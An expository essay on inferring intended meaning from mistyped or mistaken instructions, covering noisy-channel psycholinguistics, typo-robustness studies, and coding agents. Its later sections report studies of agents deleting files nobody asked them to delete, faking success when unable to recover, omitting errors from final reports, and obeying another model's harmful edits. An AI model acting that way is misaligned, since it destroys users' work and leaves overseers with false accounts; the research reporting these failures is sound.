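The instruction "Fix the bug in utlis.py" gives a very different result. If the user must mean a file in the project, the literal reading has a prior of zero, because no file there has that name. Nearly all the probability goes to utils.py, the only file whose name could easily be mistyped as "utlis.py". This is true however rare the typo is, because no other explanation is available.

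When a user types utlis.py, they probably mean utils.py, but they may have a file called utlis.py on their own computer that they forgot to add to the project. If one request in five concerns utils.py, one in 100,000 concerns a missing file called utlis.py, and people swap the "i" and "l" with probability 0.002, then the probability that the user means utils.py is about 98%.

A name that matches no file can still leave doubt if it is close to two real names. A user who types "Delete report_202r.csv" may have been aiming for either the 4 or the 5 key. If the two slips are equally likely, the posterior equals the prior. Without context, each file has a 50% probability of being the intended one. With the context assumed earlier, the 2025 file has a 95% probability, compared with less than 4% when the user typed "2024". The same wish is therefore much easier to infer from a typo that matches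 no file than from one that matches the wrong file.

Jurafsky and Martin's main example, the misspelling "acress", has the same structure. A typist is about thirteen times as likely to leave the "t" out of "actress" as to type "e" for the "o" of "across", but "across" is about thirteen times as common a word, so the two candidates are almost equally probable, with "across" slightly ahead. The misspelling came from the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose", and once the calculation includes the words on either side, "actress" is much more probable.

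Finally, suppose the instruction is "Create utlis.py". No such file exists, but that isn't a sign of an error, because the files people ask an agent to create almost never exist yet. The agent has to judge by how often people want each name. Assume that out of 100,000 users who request a new file, 1,000 want utils.py and one wants utlis.py. About two of the 1,000 will mistype the name as "utlis.py", and the one user who wants utlis.py will almost certainly type it correctly. The probability that the user meant utils.py is therefore about two in three. But if the project already contains utils.py, few users will ask for it again. If only 10 in 100,000 do, the probability drops to about 2%.

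### How people read implausible sentences

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether people's interpretations follow this pattern. The participants took part online, as Dizikes reports in *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*. They read sentences that described absurd events but were close in wording to sensible ones, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." The researchers then asked, "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Participants who answered "no" had followed the literal wording, in which the candle receives the daughter, while those who answered "yes" had in effect put back a missing "to" before "the daughter".

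Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the proportion of literal answers in each condition:

| Condition | Literal answers |
|---|---|
| The sensible sentence is two changes away | 93.4% |
| The sensible sentence is one change away | 56.1% |
| – the change restores a missing word | 46.0% |
| – the change removes an extra word | 66.1% |
| One change away, with errors in half of the filler sentences | 42.7% |
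| One change away, with more absurd sentences in the experiment | 72.6% |

Each difference corresponds to a term in the formula. Two errors are less likely than one, so readers seldom turned "The ball kicked the girl" into "The ball was kicked by the girl". An omission can remove only one of the few words in the sentence, whereas an insertion could add any word in the language. Any particular insertion is therefore less likely, so readers were less ready to repair "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Errors in the filler sentences gave readers reason to expect more errors. When the share of absurd sentences rose from one in eight to five in sixteen, readers had reason to think that the writer meant absurd things.

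The last result suggests that the differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages themselves. People who read one strange sentence after another in an experiment probably accept absurd literal meanings more readily than they would in a message from a colleague.

Gibson also describes an experiment that comes close to testing malapropisms. Twenty-four people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote" while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. "Antidote" produced a late response called the P600, which Gibson takes to mark the correction of an error. When the sentence ended in "hearse", which resembles no suitable word, there was no P600. Both words also produced an earlier response typical of unexpected words. These results agree with Davidson's explanation of how hearers understand Mrs Malaprop.

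### Readers' expectations about errors

Readers also learn which errors to expect from a particular source. Ryskin and colleagues (2018) asked people to correct sentences, some of which contained obvious errors. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reports that one group saw swapped words, as in "rescued by the fireman in the time of nick", and another saw a mixture of errors. The first group was more likely to change "the oven cleaned the grandmother" to "the grandmother cleaned the oven".

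Expectations about a speaker can mislead listeners too. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Lev-Ari in which people followed spoken instructions to click on pictures. After asking for a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, the speaker said "click the ferry", which in the local dialect sounds the same as "fairy". The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. Listeners mistakenly clicked the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made errors earlier, because they relied less on the word and more on the theme of the pictures.

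A formula like this can recover what people intend only if its error rates match the errors people make. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, tested this with sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant one gift and written "are" for "is", or meant several and left the "s" off "gifts". About 100 people in one study and 120 in another edited such sentences to show what they thought the writer intended. A separate group rated how likely somebody would be to say each version.

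Most participants changed the verb, but they did so less often when the rated plausibility favoured several gifts over one. The error rates that best explained their corrections resembled those in experiments on speaking and writing, where people get the verb wrong more often than they drop the "s". If readers had assumed only that small errors were more likely than large ones, they should have thought a missing "s" at least as probable as "are" for "is". A tool that just picks the file with the nearest name takes no account of how often people make each kind of error. Many spelling correctors take some account of it by counting a swap of two neighbouring letters, as in "utlis", as one change instead of two.

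Qian and Levy's results leave open whether readers give the prior the right weight. In their model, the ideal weight is 1 if the ratings measure people's expectations accurately. The best fit was about 4.1, which would mean that readers rely on plausibility too much. But when the priors came from GPT-2, an early language model, the best fit was about 0.56, which would mean that readers rely on plausibility too little. They also studied only one kind of grammatical error.

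Whether readers infer a mistake also depends on their task. In *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025), readers answered questions about German sentences like "The bone ate the dachshund". When the word order was ordinary, they seldom concluded that the writer had swapped the two nouns. But when told to correct such sentences, they often swapped the nouns. Bader and Meng suggest that the prior differs between the tasks, because someone told to correct a sentence is less inclined to believe that the writer meant it. If a user types "Copy report_2024.csv over report_2025.csv" with the names the wrong way round, the recipient might miss the mistake for the same reason, since their task is to carry out the request, not to proofread it.

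Bader and Meng note that some researchers instead attribute non-literal answers to quick, shallow reading or to errors that arise only when people answer the question. The experiments show that readers' answers vary with plausibility and error rates much as the formula predicts, but given these other explanations, they don't show that readers calculate anything like it.

### Errors that readers miss

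Readers sometimes understand the intended meaning without noticing that the words are wrong. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people say "two", even if they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated this "Moses illusion", found that people with the relevant knowledge answered 52.3% of such questions as if nothing were wrong. The illusion disappeared when the name was "Nixon", which has no connection with the story.

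Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, found evidence against the idea that people notice the error and politely ignore it. They offered the answer "can't say" and told participants to choose it for questions that could not be answered. In their first experiment, 98 students each saw 40 questions, 20 of them faulty. On average, they gave the "Moses" type of answer to 9.7 of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for 7.9. Some may not have known the right name, since similar students could supply it only about 70% of the time. But the illusion persisted across four experiments with 914 participants in all, and paying people for correct answers reduced it only slightly.

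The noisy-channel formula can explain why readers accept "Moses" more easily than "Nixon", because a speaker who means Noah is far more likely to say "Moses". *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the same idea to sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to say what they mean. But the formula gives only the probability of each intended message, not whether a reader who settles on the right one is aware of having changed anything.

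That difference matters when someone relies on a reader to report mistakes. A reader who takes "Moses" for "Noah" without noticing gives the answer the questioner wanted, but can't warn them that the name is wrong. File names in a series are at least as alike as Moses and Noah, so a user who rereads "Delete report_2024.csv" before sending it may see the year they meant instead of the one they typed. This is only an analogy, because the participants were answering other people's questions, not checking their own typing.

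### Whether the formula supplies the rules Davidson denied

Davidson held that no strict rules lead a hearer to a passing theory. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, he used "strategy" for "the mysterious process" by which people combine what they know in advance with what they have just heard. The formula makes that combination much less mysterious, because it is a strict rule that people can teach and program.

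Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, developed a model of this kind with Davidson's prior and passing theories in mind. Their hearer has beliefs at two levels, about what a word means to people in general and about what it means to the current partner. The hearer starts from general usage with a stranger, then revises their beliefs about that partner and, more gradually, about everyone after each exchange. The model accounts for experiments in which people repeatedly describe odd figures to a partner. They may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and end with "martini", but they go back to longer descriptions with a new partner.

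The same reasoning applies to "Add authorization", except that the likelihood is of confusing two words rather than mistyping one. We assume that the context makes a password check four times as likely as rules about permissions (0.8 to 0.2). We also assume that one in ten users who want a password check call it "authorization", as do nine in ten of those who want permissions. The probability that the user wants a password check is then 31%. If this user has already called the login page "the authorization screen", we might raise the one in ten to nine in ten, which brings the probability to 80%.

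But the formula needs estimates that it does not produce. Some can be obtained, including the likelihood, which is a precise version of Davidson's "rules of thumb" about probable errors. Jurafsky and Martin's corrector estimates it from counts of how often typists confuse each pair of letters, and Qian and Levy compared readers' estimates with experimental counts of grammatical errors. Davidson was too pessimistic about this part of the process.

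Listing the candidates is harder. Hawkins and colleagues use a fixed set of words and possible meanings in their simulations, so the computer can list every possibility. A simple spelling corrector considers only words one change away from the one typed, so it would never get from "authorization" to "authentication". No list could cover every new way speakers may use a word.

His argument applies most strongly to the prior. The 0.95 for the 2025 report reflected a judgment that the user had called the file out of date, that people delete files they no longer need, and that nothing since had changed the user's mind. No table of typing errors contains that information. Language models can estimate some priors, and those that Qian and Levy took from GPT-2 agreed fairly well with people's ratings. But those estimates concern what people in general are likely to write, while the agent has to judge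 what this user wants now. So the formula does not answer the doubt that Pietroski finds in Davidson about any *complete* theory of understanding.

Two agents can therefore follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions about "Delete report_2024.csv". An agent that has seen the user insist on keeping the 2024 report might assign the corrected reading a probability of 95%. An agent that has seen only the instruction, and starts by treating the two files as equally likely to be the intended one, would assign it 0.2%.

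## What language models and coding agents do with mistaken instructions

The noisy-channel formula describes how an ideal reader weighs the typed words against what the writer probably wanted. Experiments show how close AI systems come to that ideal, but their failures have two possible sources. An agent can delete the wrong file because the user typed the wrong name or because the agent misread the right one.

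### Misspelled requests

Typos still made openly available models somewhat less accurate in 2025. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 of them, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, using MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on the keyboards of different languages. Both large and small models lost accuracy, and adding more worked examples before the question did not make them more robust. In one example, a model failed to reach the right answer when the question contained typos, whether it was in English, German or Russian.

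People easily read past many typos. But language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar chunks. The scores don't show whether a model misread the word or made a mistake later in its reasoning. They are also from models available by October 2025, and the scores of the leading models of late 2026 may drop less.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most of this research uses English. Japanese typists usually enter the sound of a word, and software called an input method editor (IME) converts it into characters. A wrong conversion can produce a correctly written word that only sounds like the intended one, as with John Kerry's "wasabi", rather than a misspelling like "utlis.py".

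Researchers have also tested changes of tone and style in medicine. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains short descriptions of patients in several versions, which differ in gender, style or format. Although the clinical content stayed the same, models changed their treatment recommendations with the patient's gender and the style of the language more than clinicians did. If the style had been a good reason to change the treatment, as a rambling message might be if it were a sign of confusion, the clinicians should have responded to it too.

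*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) likewise reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients speak for themselves. It cites a 2025 MIT study, *The Medium Is the Message*, on how typos and informal wording in patients' messages affect models' clinical decisions. Patients who write this way have not misused a word or described anything falsely, and a doctor would usually know what they meant.

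### Errors that a model should leave alone

A model can also correct too much. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger. In "Resisting Correction", one of the 11 winning tasks, models saw two examples of faithful copying and then had to repeat exactly a sentence containing an error. One such sentence included the phrase "follow prios over directions", and the model had to continue the copy with either "prios", as written, or "priors".

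Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse in two of the series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model draws on both its training text and the prompt, and that larger models rely more on the training text. Because the user asked for a copy, it doesn't matter that the writer of the sentence probably meant "priors".

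*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the trend reversed in even larger models on six of the eleven winning tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the copying task on three models that reason before they answer (Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3). All three did better when they reasoned for longer.

More recent evidence comes from models that read images. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in pages of web text, printed the pages, and asked 15 systems to extract the text. In one version, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". They gave the general-purpose models no instruction about errors. The table shows how often some of the systems replaced a scrambled English word with the original.

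| System | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|
| Traditional text-recognition software | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.63% |

Traditional software identifies characters one by one without predicting words, so such predictions can't introduce errors. The result for Gemini-3-Flash shows that a model that does predict words can still copy faithfully. The worst system in the table, olmOCR, was trained specifically to extract text from documents, so specialized training doesn't guarantee a faithful copy.

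The scrambled words also led to errors on the words around them. For some general-purpose models, the error rate on unaltered words was several times the rate on clean pages, and for Qwen3-VL-4B it was 7.3 times as high. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote an altered word when its internal encoding of that word stayed close to its encoding of the original, and copied what was on the page when the two encodings differed enough. People similarly overlook "Moses" but not "Nixon".

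A model that silently corrects a mistake can hide evidence that someone needs. Suppose a program crashes because a line of code refers to "utlis.py", and the user sends an agent a screenshot of the error message. If the agent reads the name as "utils.py", it recovers what the programmer meant to type but misses the cause of the crash.

### Meanings that the user assigns

Another prize-winning task, "Redefine", tested whether models would follow a new definition, as Lewis Carroll's reader does in agreeing to let "white" mean "black". One item redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual value of π will answer 3. In every model series that McKenzie and colleagues evaluated, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series, the largest did no better than chance.

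The best current models have almost no trouble with these items. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) tested models on all 1,244 of them. GPT-6-astra followed the assigned meaning on 99.8%, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models used the usual meanings on about 98% of the items, as a sensible human reader would.

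Models can also use a word in its assigned sense when they write. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that "letter" means mouse and gave it the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" as the next word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%.

Models have more difficulty when a term has a special meaning but its definition is missing. To test this, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked models multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on what the terms meant. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the models did not see the definitions.

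| Kind of term | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a special meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Familiar words caused more errors than invented ones. In the same way, "report_2024.csv" is a harder slip to catch than "utlis.py".

Asking again did not reliably expose the errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For common words with special meanings, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Asking the model to explain the term first raised its overall accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because its explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 right answers wrong. Giving it the real definition raised accuracy to 96.6%.

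Suppose a user has told a colleague, but not the agent, that "clean up" means deleting the invoices. These results suggest that the agent would confidently tidy the folder instead, and that asking it whether it was sure would do little to reveal the misunderstanding.

In real documents, the reader may have a clue that a word has a special meaning. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution contract that requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the "Trademarks", and elsewhere limits that word to the names in an exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra saw only the reporting clause and wrongly answered that the duty covered a similar name outside the exhibit. The clause doesn't give the narrower meaning, but contracts define their capitalized terms, so a careful reader would look for a definition. The contract results are less certain than the others because a model drafted the answer keys. When two other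 models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources, both supported the key for 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions.

None of these tests covers a user who types "Add authorization" but wants a password check. The errors on familiar words suggest that an agent without other clues would add permission rules and express no doubt.

### False beliefs in a request

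If a user calls load_legacy "the unused function" when it is in use, an agent can accept the claim, correct it silently or point out the mistake. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that most models tended to align with opinions that users included in medical questions. It advises users not to present uncertain information as definite or as coming from an authority. The experiments covered only single questions, without further exchanges in which a doctor or a model might discover the mistake.

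A coding agent has an advantage here because it can check many claims against the project. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu on what agents do when the instructions and the code disagree. They created 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file (a document that tells agents how to work on the project) prescribing a coding style that the existing code did not use. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices. Claude Code often acknowledged the conflict but followed the file anyway. Adding one sentence that told the agents to prioritize the existing code reversed this tendency.

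It isn't clear that the agents were wrong to follow the file. A style rule describes what the maintainers want, and they may want new code to differ from old code. Whether a function is unused, by contrast, is a question of fact that a search can usually settle.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) blames "blind obedience" to incorrect instructions for damage that code models then fail to undo. In one logged failure, Qwen3-Coder-Next started with a damaged program that passed 30 of 99 tests, crashed on 47 and gave wrong answers on 22. It revised the program up to five times on instructions from another model, GPT-5.1 Codex, which could see the code but not the test results. The final program no longer crashed, but it gave the wrong answer on all 99 tests. This is one case from a collection of failures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The user's role was also played by a model,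 and a person might have run the program and changed the instructions after the first bad result.

### A test folder that had moved

The most detailed evidence about wrong paths comes from a study of real errors in outdated instruction files, published by Mehtiyev and colleagues in November 2026. For example, the project pyflow has an instruction file that tells agents to test part of the code with the command "pytest tests/ifds". That was correct until 14 July 2026, when the maintainers moved the tests to another folder. They edited the file twice after that without changing the line.

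The researchers found two more such lines in other projects. One described the steps for adding a component and named a folder that had since moved, and the other gave the old location of a piece of code. They then planted 22 small bugs across the three projects and asked two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. Each task had three versions, which differed only in whether the stale line was left alone, corrected or removed. With repeats, this gave 732 runs.

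| | Test command | Procedure | Code location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the old path, stale line left alone | 78 of 80 | 55 of 80 | 0 of 84 |
| Used the old path, line corrected | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 84 |
| Used the old path, line removed | 1 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 84 |
| Fixed the bug, stale line left alone | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 84 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when their task called for the information in it. Every task in pyflow ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent tried the old test command. The third file gave the old location of code that no task required, and no agent looked there. Deleting a stale line was less effective than correcting it, because some agents guessed the old folder from the project's structure.

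In half of the procedure tasks, the request was more up to date than the instruction file, because the bug report named the faulty function and its current module. Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of those 20 runs, and Haiku did so in 4. The agents rarely explained where a path had come from, and mentioned the instruction file in only 2 of the 133 runs that used an old path.

When the agents ran the old test command, pytest couldn't find the test folder, ran no tests and reported an error. But the agents had usually passed its output to a second program, such as "tail", which prints only the last few lines. A shell normally treats a chain of programs as successful if the last one succeeds, so the whole command counted as a success because "tail" had worked. The output still showed that no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished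 fix ran no tests, compared with none of the 40 runs with the corrected command.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agents went on to reach the right place, usually within a few steps and most often by searching the project. Sonnet took about two extra steps per run with the stale test command (7.8 against 5.8), but the researchers treat that estimate as exploratory. They found no clear difference in effort in the other cases.

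Agents that recovered from the error usually didn't report it. Only 21 of the 133 final reports named the mismatch. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the faulty function, but in none of 20 when the report was vague. With the vague reports, it had usually run into the problem early, while reproducing the bug, rather than while checking its own fix. No agent corrected the wrong command or suggested correcting it in its final report. Nobody had asked them to, but the next agent to work on the project will find the same error.

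*Failure as a Process* (2026) also found that agents working from a command line had recovered from at least one error in 71% of their successful runs. When an agent could not recover, it often faked a success instead of reporting the failure. Repeatedly repairing the wrong cause accounted for 39% of all wasted work.

Unlike the user's errors, the stale lines were true when the maintainers wrote them and became false later, and the people who "asked" for the bug fixes had made no mistake. The old paths matched nothing in the project, so an agent that tried one could discover the error, as it could with "utlis.py". The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents would have behaved if the old path had led to different working tests. They could then have run the wrong tests, seen them pass and had no reason to search further.

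### Misread intentions in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. It found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misinterpreted the request in 26.95% of these episodes, and had broken an explicit rule set by the developer in 38.33%.

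These are shares of the recorded conflicts, not of all requests. The researchers could not count developers who noticed a problem and fixed it without mentioning it. They distinguished what a developer explicitly asks for (instructions) from what the developer actually wants (intentions). This is close to the distinction between conventional meaning and speaker's meaning, though a person may want more than they meant by a request.

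Most of the misreadings were plausible. In 44.10% of them, the developer had left out something important, and the agent filled the gap with a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with links between them, but the agent built a page that keeps loading more items as the user scrolls. The request needed more detail, but it contained no slip or malapropism to correct, because "pagination" was the right word for what the developer wanted.

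Errors in the developers' own wording are hard to find in these figures. The researchers initially had a separate category for inconsistent instructions but merged it with the one for incomplete instructions, partly because it covered only 0.11% of cases. That low share doesn't show that people rarely contradict themselves, because an episode counted only if the developer objected to something the agent did. A developer who notices their own typo may just send the request again.

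The labels are also uncertain. The model GPT-5.4 found and classified the episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and accepted 93% as genuine. Causes were harder to judge. The experts gave the same causes in only 65% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the model's labels matched their final, agreed labels in 72%. The conversations seldom recorded a solution, and in 91.49% of the cases where they did, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

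### Right instructions, wrong actions

Some studies use requests that contain no error, so any mistake is the agent's own. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that includes several file-management tasks. For one task, the researchers took a folder of two to nine related source files and added a file from an unrelated project, whose references to other code no longer worked. They gave the agent the folder's location and asked it to remove the irrelevant file. Only the added file fitted that description, and an agent could identify it by checking which code each file refers to. Agents sometimes skipped this check and deleted the wrong file.

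Across all the file tasks, agents deleted something nobody had asked them to delete in 3.5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it. GPT-5 in the smolagents framework had the highest rate, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 12%. These figures combine four kinds of task, so they don't measure how often agents chose wrongly in the folder with the stray file. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

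Telling agents to be careful did not help consistently. Do and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash with extra rules in the prompt, such as one about inspecting the relevant files first. Unrequested deletions rose from 3.33% to 5.00% in the smolagents framework but fell from 7.00% to 4.50% in OpenHands. Giving the agents a small set of rules and special tools chosen for each task worked better, cutting the average rate of all misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

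An agent's mistake often starts with a false claim about the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 attempts by four openly available models to solve software problems. The researchers checked factual claims in the models' written reasoning against the problem statement, the original code and the documentation. At least 13.5% of the claims about how the existing code worked were false, compared with 5.5% of the claims about what the task required. Two thirds of the incorrect solutions (127 of 188) contained defects that the researchers traced to false claims. When they corrected such a claim and let the model continue, it fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases.

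So these agents were more often wrong about the project than about the request. But Wang and colleagues treated the problem statement as an authority, so their method doesn't allow for a mistake by the person who wrote it. If someone wrote in the statement that load_legacy was unused, but the code used it, the two authorities, statement and code, would conflict.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) studied about 43,000 runs of coding agents in everyday use at Meta over five weeks. An automatic classifier judged that the agent had failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of the runs and had made changes nobody requested in 6.62%. In one example, the user named a tool for reviewing code, and the agent did the review without it.

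The definition of not following instructions covers both the user's explicit instructions and the user's intent. Normally the two agree, as they did with the review tool. But suppose a user makes clear that the 2025 report should be deleted and the 2024 report kept, then types "Delete report_2024.csv". An agent that deletes the 2025 report has departed from the explicit instruction but followed the intent. A classifier that relied on the typed words would record a failure by the agent, even though the agent had corrected the user's slip.

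The tests with MulTypo isolated the effect of a user's typos by asking the same questions with and without them. None of these studies of agents does the same for a wrong file name or a misused technical term in the user's own request. The three-version design that Mehtiyev and colleagues used for instruction files could be adapted to do so. Agents would receive the same project and task, with the file name "report_2025.csv" typed correctly, mistyped as "report_202r.csv", or mistyped as "report_2024.csv".

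Without the correctly typed version, an experimenter who saw agents delete the wrong file in 10% of runs might blame the typo, although agents in the benchmark made unrequested deletions at similar rates when the request was correct. Some runs would also need an earlier message showing which report the user wanted to keep. Otherwise, an agent told to "Delete report_2024.csv" would have no evidence of a slip, and the experiment could not distinguish agents that notice such evidence from agents that ignore it.

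## When an assistant should correct, report or stop

An agent that suspects a mistake in an instruction can follow the literal reading, act on the corrected reading silently, act on the corrected reading and report the correction, or stop and check with the user. The recognizability requirement determines which intentions count, but the choice among these options also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

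### Weighing a wrong guess against a question

Suppose a user says the 2025 report is out of date, then types "Delete report_2024.csv". Under the earlier assumptions for the noisy-channel formula, the chance that the user meant the 2025 report is 3.7%. Suppose also that deleting the wrong file causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and that asking the user causes a loss of 1 and always gets the right answer. The expected loss of an action is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is wrong.

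| Option | Nobody can restore a deleted file | The user can restore it at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 2024 report, as typed | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Delete the 2025 report instead | 96.3 | 4.8 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |

The agent should check with the user first if the deletion is permanent, and go ahead as typed if it's reversible. In general, asking is better when the chance of error exceeds the harm done by asking divided by the harm done by the error. That threshold is 1% for the permanent deletion and 20% for the reversible one.

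Being confident that the user made a slip doesn't always justify acting on the corrected reading either. If the user had insisted on keeping the 2024 report, the corrected reading might have a probability of 95%. Permanently deleting the 2025 report would still carry an expected loss of 5, five times the loss from asking a question. The agent can also reduce the possible loss by moving the file to a holding folder instead of deleting it, in which case the second column applies.

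### What the sum leaves out

The calculation covers only the readings an agent has thought of. An agent that never considers the 2025 report sees no chance of error and no reason to ask. Even an agent that considers it, but has seen only the instruction, would put the chance of a slip at 0.2% and the expected loss at 0.2, so it would go ahead. Protection against such errors has to work even when the agent suspects nothing, for example by keeping a copy of every file it deletes.

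The second column also applies only if somebody discovers the mistake. A user who never learns that the wrong report is gone won't restore it, so the loss is 100 again. If users notice half the time, the average loss from a wrong deletion is 52.5 and the expected loss from going ahead is about 2, so asking is better. With these numbers, going ahead makes sense only if users notice at least 77% of wrong deletions. They are much more likely to notice if the agent reports "I deleted report_2024.csv" instead of "Done", but agents often leave out such details, as they did with the outdated paths.

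Silent correction can do harm even when the correction is right. A user who asks for "authorization" when they mean authentication, and gets a working login page, has no reason to doubt the word. They may use it next in a contract with an outside developer, who then builds access permissions instead of a login.

Asking the user doesn't always catch a slip either. "Do you want to delete report_2024.csv?" repeats the typed name, and a user who misreads 2024 as the year they meant will answer yes. The agent should name both files and mention the earlier remark about the 2025 report. If it asks whenever the chance of a slip is 3.7%, about 26 of every 27 users will reply that they meant what they typed, and people who get many such questions stop reading them.

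### Do What I Mean

Programmers met these problems long before language models existed. According to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*, Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", into a version of the programming language Lisp in 1968. Lisp normally stopped with an error when it reached a name without a value or an undefined function. With DWIM on, the system first tried to correct the name, using the context of the computation and the user's previous actions and mistakes. If it found a correction, the program carried on as though no error had occurred. The user could reject a correction by typing N, according to Xerox PARC's *DWIM Operation*.

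Because DWIM ran only after an error, it could repair the equivalent of "utlis.py" but not of "report_2024.csv". According to the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typos, and it often made a mess of other people's. Some of them said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". In noisy-channel terms, the program had the wrong likelihoods for those users. It could also misjudge what kind of thing the user was typing. *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands* (Sannella, 1984) is a bug report about such a fault, with the impact marked "Annoying" and the frequency given as every time.

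The Jargon File also has a story about a deletion, and Corderoy (2020) repeats part of it in *V9 shell*, a message to a mailing list on the history of Unix. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto. Another programmer there typed "delete *$" to free some disk space. The editor added "$" to the names of its backup files, and "*" stands for any string of characters, so the command would have deleted the backup files, but there were none. The interpreter reported that nothing matched "*$", treated the command as "delete *", and began deleting every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

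His command contained no mistake, and following it literally would have done nothing. The program took the lack of matching files as a sign of error. That is reasonable for "Fix the bug in utlis.py", which makes no sense if the file doesn't exist, but not for a request to remove whatever backups there are. The program reported its correction as the deletion started, which may be how he was able to stop it, but it would have been better to ask first.

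Corderoy's message also quotes Doug McIlroy, one of the pioneers of Unix, who wrote that "silent correction is a terrible idea". Another member of the list had illustrated the danger with two commands. The first is meant to take the user to a folder they want to empty, but they mistype its name and the system silently takes them to one with a similar name. The second, typed correctly, deletes everything there. The correction looks safe on its own because changing folders is harmless and easy to reverse, but it leads to damage when the user types the next command without knowing about it.

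Teitelman also worked on making mistakes easier to recover from. Teitelman (1972) described a "programmer's assistant" that kept a list of the user's recent requests. The user could fix a slight error in a request without retyping it all, and could undo the effects of earlier requests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called an earlier version's strategy "do what I mean" and doubted that this was enough. OpenAI has since gone further in that direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin,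 2026), the foundation of the new version is that the model should grasp what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

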